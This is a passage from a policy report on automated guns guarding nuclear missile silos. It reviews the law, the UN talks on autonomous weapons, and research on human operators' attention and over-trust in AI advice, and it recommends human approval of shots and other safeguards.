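In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a case about a cruder automatic weapon, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at whoever opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The gun wounded a man who had come looking for old bottles and jars. The court reasoned that owners may not do with a device what they could not lawfully do in person. The ruling doesn't bind the Air Force, and its principle might help the Air Force, since a guard at a silo may sometimes lawfully shoot. But it suggests a sensible test for an automatic gun, which is whether a guard standing at the fence would have been entitled to fire.

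International human rights law is stricter than the American rules. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms, which are not binding, permit intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Killing someone about to set off explosives beside a nuclear warhead would probably meet that standard, but killing the three protesters at Y-12 with their hammer would not.

Russia's military guard regulations require a sentry to order an intruder to halt, warn that he will shoot, and fire into the air, and to shoot at the intruder only if these steps fail. He may fire without warning if someone openly attacks him or the site. Dym-2's loudspeakers could broadcast the spoken warnings, and its single-shot mode might allow a warning shot. But if the intruder were running, the operator would have only about half a minute for the whole sequence. The regulations are written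 for a human sentry at his post, and it is not publicly known how the missile forces apply them to an operator at a screen.

Under the law of armed conflict, by contrast, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier for being on the other side, without warning him or waiting for him to do something threatening, unless the enemy has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that soldiers must also avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

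The law of war and peacetime law may both apply at the same fence. Because Russia is at war with Ukraine, a guard at Kozelsk may legally shoot a Ukrainian commando on sight, but peacetime rules still protect a local man out poaching. A gun that detects people by heat and movement cannot distinguish between them. In a crisis between two countries that are not yet at war, even a human guard may not know which rules apply, because the intruder's arrival may be the first act of the war.

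### What Russia has published

Breshenkov and Nechayev, of the Russian National Guard's main research centre, write that no country, including Russia, has set legal rules for using military robots. They are wrong about other countries, since the American directive is more than a decade old, but they are well placed to know about Russia. They say Russian law does not provide for a robot to decide by itself to strike "an adversary (intruder)", and that practice in the war in Ukraine has developed much faster than the law. Russia has also not settled who is responsible when a robot harms someone.

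The word "intruder" suggests that the two researchers had guard duty in mind as well as the battlefield. They want a law that names the people responsible for a robot's actions, not a ban. The law would leave room for more autonomy, partly because a robot that decides more for itself is harder to stop by jamming. They also describe giving AI more authority to use weapons against intruders as international practice, but give no example. The record of guard guns elsewhere doesn't support this claim, since DODAAM's customers reportedly all chose to keep a person in charge of firing.

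Their article gives the views of two researchers in a different service, and the missile forces may have unpublished internal rules. In the UN talks, Russia has accepted that people should control weapons but insisted that each state choose its own form of control. Under that position, an automatic silo gun would be acceptable if Moscow considered the controls on it sufficient.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

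States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They make decisions by consensus, so any state can block one.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This would include a machine gun in a concrete well that is connected to a radar and set to fire by itself, but not one that waits for an operator's approval.

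But the same sentence opens with a phrase that would limit the definition to the scope of the CCW. The phrase is in brackets, which diplomats use for disputed wording. The CCW applies to armed conflicts and explicitly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A peacetime shooting at a silo would normally be an isolated act of violence, so even a strict new protocol might not apply to the gun until a war had started.

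The group of government experts running the talks adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to delegates. The Washington Post reports that American and Russian diplomats weakened the text at the end, over about 15 hours of closed talks with some ten lawyers on each side. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that the text no longer requires autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably, or a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

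For a guard gun, the change in the text's scope matters more. *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, an account of the same story in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, cites Human Rights Watch as reporting that the negotiators narrowed that scope from all of international law to the law of armed conflict. Human rights law, which is what protects a poacher at the fence, still binds states, but the new instrument would add nothing to it.

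The final text keeps the principle that complying with the law of armed conflict requires human control and judgement. States disagree about how much control that requires. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegation said that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a gun that somebody switched on in the evening and checked in the morning might comply.

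The review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide what would follow. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. More than 100 states favoured a treaty. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua cites The Guardian as reporting that Russia drew out the negotiations to obstruct tougher limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

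The two states with by far the most nuclear weapons thus resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. Their objections concern such weapons in general, and neither has cited guns that guard missile silos, which would be a tiny part of what a treaty covered.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a rule that would fit a silo gun much better. Its working paper for the experts' last session recommended banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" (ICRC, 2026). The ban would clearly cover an automatic gun that shoots people at a fence. Remote-controlled guns and guns with a human in the loop would remain legal. The rule also avoids the problem of telling a saboteur from a farmer, because the gun could not fire at either without a person's decision.

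The Red Cross would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. This would cause more problems for a missile base, because the drones its guards worry about may be ordinary commercial models. A hobbyist's quadcopter carrying a saboteur's explosive charge is a military objective because of its use, not its nature. An automatic gun that fired at any small drone would probably break the rule, but an operator would have only five or six seconds to approve a shot at a drone 150 m away. A base that accepted the Red Cross limits would need sensors that detect drones much farther out, or would have to rely on jamming.

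The ban on targeting people would hinder a base's defense much less, since an intruder on foot is slow. The best military argument for an exception is the possibility of a large assault, but repelling one is about the least likely use for a gun at a silo.

### Nuclear pledges

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

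None of these promises covers the firing of guns that guard missile sites. Guarding a missile is a separate function from launching it, so a state could let its silo guns fire by themselves without breaking any of the promises. Russia, whose guns are the main concern, made neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement.

The word "informing" may extend the 2022 pledge to some reports from guard systems. If a system automatically reported attackers at several silos straight to a president who was deciding whether to launch, the report would inform that decision, and one could fairly argue that the three governments had promised to have a person check it. This reading would regulate the system's reports but not its use of weapons. Regulating the reports might be more useful, because the shortest route from a guard system to a nuclear launch starts with a false report. No government is known to have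 interpreted the pledge this way.

In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that states broadly agree on human control of nuclear decisions but have not specified which actions it must cover. States also define nuclear command differently. The American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring events and giving orders, while the Chinese term refers mainly to command-and-control software. Alarms from a missile field might therefore count as part of nuclear command under the American definition but probably not under the Chinese one.

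### Is a separate rule worth having?

The case against a new rule begins with existing law, under which shooting a harmless person at a fence is unlawful almost everywhere, whether a sentry or a machine does it. A state that ignores that law may ignore a new pledge too. Outsiders could not verify a pledge, because the firing mode may be a software setting. Governments also regard guarding their own bases as a domestic matter, and adding armed guard robots to talks on nuclear launch decisions might delay agreement on those decisions, which matter far more.

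However, the existing rules were not written for a nuclear crisis. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials check whether a weapon is reliable, lawful and hard to tamper with, and whether its design accounts for risks to people who are not targets. None of the listed criteria concerns how a rival nuclear power might interpret a shooting. The Department of Defense also aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which makes sense on a battlefield full of enemies. But real attackers almost never come to a silo, so even a very low rate of mistakes could mean that most of the people shot by an automatic gun there were harmless.

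A public commitment to human control of the robots' guns can be worthwhile even if it cannot be verified. Outsiders cannot check the 2022 and 2024 promises about launch decisions either, but governments thought them worth making. Officers could cite the commitment when a commander wants to switch the guns to automatic. It would also make a government's account of an accident easier to test, because investigators would have to find either an operator who approved the shot or a malfunction.

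A narrow pledge would meet most of the other objections. Each nuclear-armed state could declare that no gun at a nuclear site will fire at a person unless a human has approved that shot. The pledge would not cover shots at drones, where the time pressure is real, and it would not have to wait for the UN talks. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify, in bilateral or multilateral talks, the features of AI systems they find destabilising. Automatic fire by guns guarding missile bases could be one of these features.

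The main drawback of the pledge would arise when a base lost contact with its guns, because a gun that needs an operator's approval would then be useless. The guards would have to drive out, as they do now. The United States would probably give up nothing it has today, because the Air Force describes its guns as remote-controlled. The pledge would also match what Russian officials have reported about the gun at Kozelsk.

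## Command arrangements for guard robots and the limits of human operators

A rule that a person must approve every shot works only if that person has time to look and is paying attention. Operators usually have enough time when the target is on foot, if sensors detect it well outside the gun's range. They have much less when the target is a drone. Staying attentive is harder, because an operator at a silo may go a whole career without seeing a real attacker.

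### How long the operator has

The Kozelsk gun's radar can reportedly detect a person about 7.2 km away. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, that person would take about 86 minutes to reach the gun. The operator has far less time if nobody notices the person until they are within the gun's range, which is 400 m at Kozelsk and 150 m for a Dym-2 module.

| Target | Time to cross the last 400 m | Time to cross the last 150 m |
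|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1.4 m/s | 4 min 46 s | 1 min 47 s |
| Runner, 5 m/s | 80 s | 30 s |
| Drone, 20 m/s | 20 s | 7.5 s |

Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to bring up the right camera, ten to recognise what it shows, and ten to give a warning and watch the response. She finishes 50 seconds before a runner who starts 400 m away reaches the gun, but a runner who starts 150 m away reaches it just as she finishes. A drone starting from either distance gets there before she finishes.

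Automatic firing would save those 30 seconds only if the base had already raised the gun, as it might during an alert. The Kozelsk gun can take just as long to rise from its well, and a drone flying at 20 m/s could cover 600 m in that time. To hit that drone 150 m away, even an automatic gun might have to start rising when the drone was 750 m away. With a sensor that reaches that far, a person could decide whether to fire while the gun rises.

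The case for automatic fire is much weaker against people than against drones. A drone carrying explosives does its damage when it arrives, but a person who reaches the fence still has to get through it and then into a hardened silo, which leaves more time to decide whether to fire. A person can also hear a warning and surrender. The base can replace a hobbyist's drone shot down by mistake, but nobody can undo the shooting of a harmless person. Real attacks are so rare that most people who set off the alarm will be harmless.

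Attackers might still reach several guns at once, or the operator might miss them, as the guards did at Y-12. These risks are the best arguments for letting the guns fire at people automatically, but a base could also respond to them by adding operators and improving its alarms.

### Two anti-drone guns that wait for a person

Even some anti-drone guns are designed to fire only on a person's command. Russia's Zubr has four towed gun units, a control centre and a radar that detects drones up to 1.5 km away. According to Defence Blog's *Russia reveals how its new automated drone defense system works*, the system finds and tracks drones by itself, but an operator gives the command to fire. The state arms conglomerate Rostec confirmed delivery to the Defence Ministry in January 2026, and the first batch is guarding critical infrastructure.

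Analysts estimate Zubr's effective range against small attack drones at 370 to 450 m. A drone detected at 1.5 km and flying at 20 m/s takes about 52 seconds to come within 450 m. At 40 m/s it takes 26 seconds, which is tight but workable if the software has already aimed the gun.

Belarus offers a similar system, Adunok, for protecting factories and other sites. Reform.news' *State Military Industrial Committee Proposes Enterprise Protection System Against UAVs* reports that one operator in a shelter can control up to four modules and store up to ten priority targets. The system tracks targets automatically, but the operator makes the final decision. Its makers say the version with twin 7.62 mm machine guns reliably hits a drone 30 cm across at 400 to 500 m.

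These descriptions come from the sellers, and either weapon could have an unadvertised automatic setting. They do show that designers in both countries considered human approval compatible with shooting down drones. Approving each target separately becomes impractical when many drones arrive together. If each approval took five seconds, an operator could approve ten targets in the 52 seconds before the drones came into Zubr's range, but not the 15 that reportedly flew over Barksdale in one wave. She could approve a whole group at once, but she would then give each drone much less attention.

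### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Laboratory studies of long watches give some idea of what silo operators would face, although the participants were much busier than those operators would be. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013), people supervised simulated vehicles for four hours and had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time, but this did not always ruin their performance. The second-best participant was distracted for nearly a third of the session but kept switching his attention back to the screen, and scored only 1% below the best.

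Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues reported a more encouraging follow-up experiment in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. The required tasks took 2.1% of the time, or about five minutes a session. The students could read, eat and use laptops, yet they were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with about 44% in an earlier study. But they scored low on a test of proneness to boredom, and the best performer would win a $250 gift card. Distraction also rose to 15% in the second session, and a silo guard would work hundreds of sessions.

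The researchers also tried chimes that reminded people to look at the screen, but these did not help overall. Some participants found them confusing because they were already looking, though the chimes may have helped the most distracted person. An intruder alarm is more useful than a periodic reminder because it signals that there is something to see, but it would lose that advantage if rabbits and other animals kept setting it off.

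In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) tested a task closer to approving a shot. Each of 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. Software marked tanks in a photograph as enemies, and the student had 20 seconds to authorise a strike or refuse. The software's advice was right about 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

With the less reliable software, accuracy held up for about 45 minutes, declined over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see the end was near. The decline was milder with the more reliable software. The students also relied on the software less as time went on, even when it was usually right. Wohleber suggests that they stopped checking its advice as they tired because doing so had become an extra chore.

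These studies support short shifts at the screen and alarms that bring the operator's attention back to it. A base could also test its operators by having soldiers play intruders, with the robot's gun disconnected beforehand. None of the three experiments used trained guards or made participants responsible for a real weapon. That responsibility would probably make operators more attentive at first, but it is much less clear that the effect would last through a year without an attack.

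### When the software is wrong

An operator who is paying attention can still give in to bad advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

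When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% of the time in the second (423 participants). Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41%, worse than guessing, in the second. People also changed their minds 65% of the time when the robot was a plain machine with no human face that showed its verdict in a text box, much as a guard console might.

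These figures probably exaggerate the danger at a silo, where an operator can look again at a man who is still on her screen. The participants had only a memory of something they had seen for less than a second, so they could not check who was right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from a person or an AI and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task earlier. In the easier rounds, the picture showed everything needed for a correct answer, so participants could check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%.

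Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice puts the rates at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Even 8% would be alarming if the advice was to shoot. But when software at a silo made a mistake, it would usually be about an animal or a repair worker, which people may recognise more easily than the shape of a wing.

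Both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice, doing so in about 45% of trials. At a silo, an operator making that error could dismiss a real intruder or shoot at a target the software had correctly identified as harmless. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

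Other research suggests that over-trust depends on who is deciding and whether they can check the machine's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance on automation and four that did not. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker, or absent, in studies of experts doing tasks that matched their real work. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. This is only mildly reassuring, because people may defer to a machine without noticing.

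In a discussion of pilots supervising armed drones, *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that time pressure could make over-trust worse. A guard with 30 seconds has less chance to question what the system marks on the screen than one with ten minutes. Longer-range sensors would give the operator more time and therefore improve her judgement.

### Is sixteen guns too many for one operator?

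One operator reportedly controls 16 Dym-2 modules, which is easy on a quiet night but impossible in a gunfight. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate. It is roughly the time a robot can keep working after each instruction, divided by the time the operator spends on it.

If each gun produces one alarm a day and each alarm takes 45 seconds to check, one person could in theory handle 1,920 guns. During an attack, a remote-controlled gun needs its operator's constant attention, so one person can handle only one gun. Published estimates for other robots range from two or three people per machine to one person for 12 to 16 machines, so the Russian figure is at the high end even for less dangerous work.

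If all 16 modules raise an alarm together, one operator needs 12 minutes to check them in turn, and a runner could cover 3.6 km in that time. The operator could just about manage this with a radar that detects people at 7.2 km. If the sensors reached only 150 m, a runner would arrive before the operator had finished checking the first alarm. At least until someone has to shoot, the distance at which a base detects people therefore matters more than the number of guns each operator controls.

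Adunok's makers are promoting it for use against drones, which requires faster decisions, so a limit of four modules suits it. The difference between that limit and Dym-2's 16 is therefore poor evidence that Dym-2 fires automatically.

One person can supervise many more robots when the machines do more by themselves. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a Pentagon research programme in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, although the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. Supervising robots that steer themselves is also much easier than approving 100 separate shots.

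A sudden increase in the number of things to watch can also make operators less accurate. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Small changes in number from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but jumps of eight or more reduced it, and several people said they felt panicked. A guard who gets ten alarms after watching an empty perimeter for six hours would face a sharper change. Software could reduce the jump by grouping alarms that probably have the same cause, such as four alarms set off by one deer.

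A sensible compromise would be one person watching 16 guns, with others on duty close enough to take over some of them.

### Who decides under each arrangement

A base can divide authority between people and the gun in several ways. The table applies to guns designed to hold fire whenever they lose contact with the people who approve or supervise their shots.

| Arrangement | Who holds authority | If the link fails | Likelier error |
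|---|---|---|---|
| One person approves each shot | The operator on duty | The gun cannot fire | Failing to stop an attack |
| Two people approve each shot | Both, and either can refuse | The gun cannot fire, even if only one of them loses contact | Failing to stop an attack, more often than with one person |
| Supervised automatic fire at drones only | The officer who sets the conditions; the operator can stop the gun | The gun stops firing | Hitting a harmless drone or a crewed aircraft |
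| Automatic fire inside a closed zone | The officer who sets the zone and conditions | The gun keeps firing at anyone who meets them | Killing a guard, repair worker or trespasser |

Requiring only one person's approval is the simplest rule and the easiest to carry out in time, but it allows a single tired, mistaken or disloyal operator to kill someone. Dual control, as at F.E. Warren, reduces this risk.

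A second operator helps most when the two judge independently. If each wrongly approved 8% of bad recommendations, as the cadets did, two independent operators would both approve only about 0.6%. But two people looking at the same screen, with the same red box around a man, are likely to make the same mistake. The second person should therefore see the camera picture before seeing the software's label. Requiring both to approve also makes them more likely to refuse to fire at a real attacker. If each person wrongly refused one time in ten, two independent people would block 19% of justified shots.

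Two-person approval to fire is worth having where the base detects people early and a hardened silo makes delay tolerable, but it makes little sense for a gun with a 150 m range and no warning before intruders come within range.

Supervised automatic fire at drones has the strongest military case, especially around mobile launchers in the open, which a small drone can damage. The worst likely error is firing on a crewed aircraft. The War Zone reports that the Kozelsk gun can supposedly engage helicopters as well as drones, and American bases use helicopters to bring guards to their silos. A base with such guns would have to disable automatic fire before its own helicopters took off. It would also have to prevent the guns from aiming at people on the ground, preferably with a physical stop on each mount, because software can misclassify a person.

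Automatic fire inside a closed zone is safe only if no harmless person ever enters, and repair workers sometimes have to. In factories, a mechanic who climbs into a machine first locks its power switch off with a padlock that only the mechanic can open. A repair crew could lock out a gun in the same way, instead of relying on the control room to remember that they are inside. This would not protect a trespasser, and no published source describes such a lock on a guard gun.

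Limits on area and time are still useful when a person approves each shot. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 United Nations report that says human operators should be able to set such limits and to interrupt a weapon or switch it off. They also quote Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, who said in December 2024 that AI for automating even some of his forces' routine operations had not been "fully studied and worked out". He was not talking about guns, but his caution is hard to reconcile with letting a robot fire at people by itself.

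At most silos, it is therefore best to have one or two people approve shots at people, depending on how early the sensors detect them, and perhaps to allow supervised automatic fire against massed drones. A commander will be most tempted to loosen these rules during a crisis, when a mistaken shot would do the most harm, so the authority to change the gun's mode should be held above the base and require more than one person to use.

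### Safeguards around the gun

Some safeguards for guard robots already exist, and others are proposals for different military systems or inferences from the way these robots could fail.

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Spoken warning | Dym-2 reportedly has loudspeakers; bases elsewhere have used them on guard robots |
| Non-lethal force first | The War Zone reports remote turrets with water hoses, but not at missile bases |
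| Holding fire when contact is lost | Reported as a probable feature of Israel's Trophy on uncrewed vehicles; an inference for silo guns |
| Separation from nuclear command networks | F.E. Warren's guns reportedly have a dedicated network; full separation from launch systems is an inference |
| Action log | Reported for Dym-2 |
| Independent confirmation before an alarm goes up the chain | An inference, related to proposals for missile-warning systems |
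| Hotlines and notification | Proposed for AI-related nuclear risks; an inference for guard incidents |

Warnings and non-lethal steps are of little use if the operator can skip them. UNIDIR warns that uncrewed ground vehicles could lower the threshold for using force because they keep personnel away from danger. An operator at a safe distance can wait before firing but may still fire at once, so designers could lock the trigger until a recorded warning has played and a few seconds have passed, with an override for when someone is already shooting. A non-lethal tool such as a water hose might drive off a protester, but it would not stop an armed saboteur, and it would freeze in a Siberian winter.

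The Department of Energy's standard for remotely operated guns, DOE Standard 1047, is the closest thing to an official public checklist. It summarises the safety functions and other features that users and safety staff at the department's sites requested most often. It covers the gun's design rather than the reports a base sends to its commanders.

When operators lose contact with a robot, the safest default is for the robot to hold fire and for the site to send a patrol. The alert should read "contact lost" rather than "attack". A second cable along a different route would make these alerts less common.

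Completely separating the guard network from nuclear command is difficult in the United States, because the launch crew monitors the silos' intruder alarms. The two networks can still use different computers, cables and power supplies, and no guard alarm should feed automatically into a system that advises on a launch. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* describes an update that adds cybersecurity to safety standards that had barely changed since 1960. Those standards apply to nuclear weapons systems, and extending similar checks to the guns that guard them would be a modest next step. Su and colleagues recommend that any review of a state's nuclear safeguards consider failures of AI models, and such a review could include guard software.

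A log needs to record the operator's button presses, the sensor data, the picture on her screen and the label the software gave the target, with a copy stored away from the gun. From the button presses alone, investigators could establish that she approved the shot but not whether she had any reason to doubt it.

Independent confirmation would help prevent false reports of attackers. A base could require two kinds of evidence, such as a camera picture and a patrol's report, before telling national leaders that an attack is under way. A patrol may take an hour to arrive, so the rule needs a time limit. After ten minutes, say, the base could send the report marked "unconfirmed", with the sensor readings attached. Even so, the rule could delay news of a real raid by up to ten minutes.

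Su and colleagues suggest that states adapt crisis hotlines, such as the one Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, and adopt rules of behaviour for military AI inspired by the Soviet–American agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). A hotline suits a shooting by a guard robot better than rules for encounters between two forces, because the shooting would normally happen inside one country's own base.

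Governments could promise to notify each other quickly if a gun at a nuclear site killed a foreigner, or if an accident there might look like preparation for war. A broader promise is less realistic, because governments are unlikely to report every shot and none would want to announce that it had pulled its guards back from a silo. In its first message, the state could say that a gun had fired, that the cause was still unknown, and that it had not raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. The rival could partly check the claim about alert level, because satellites would show whether mobile launchers were leaving their bases.
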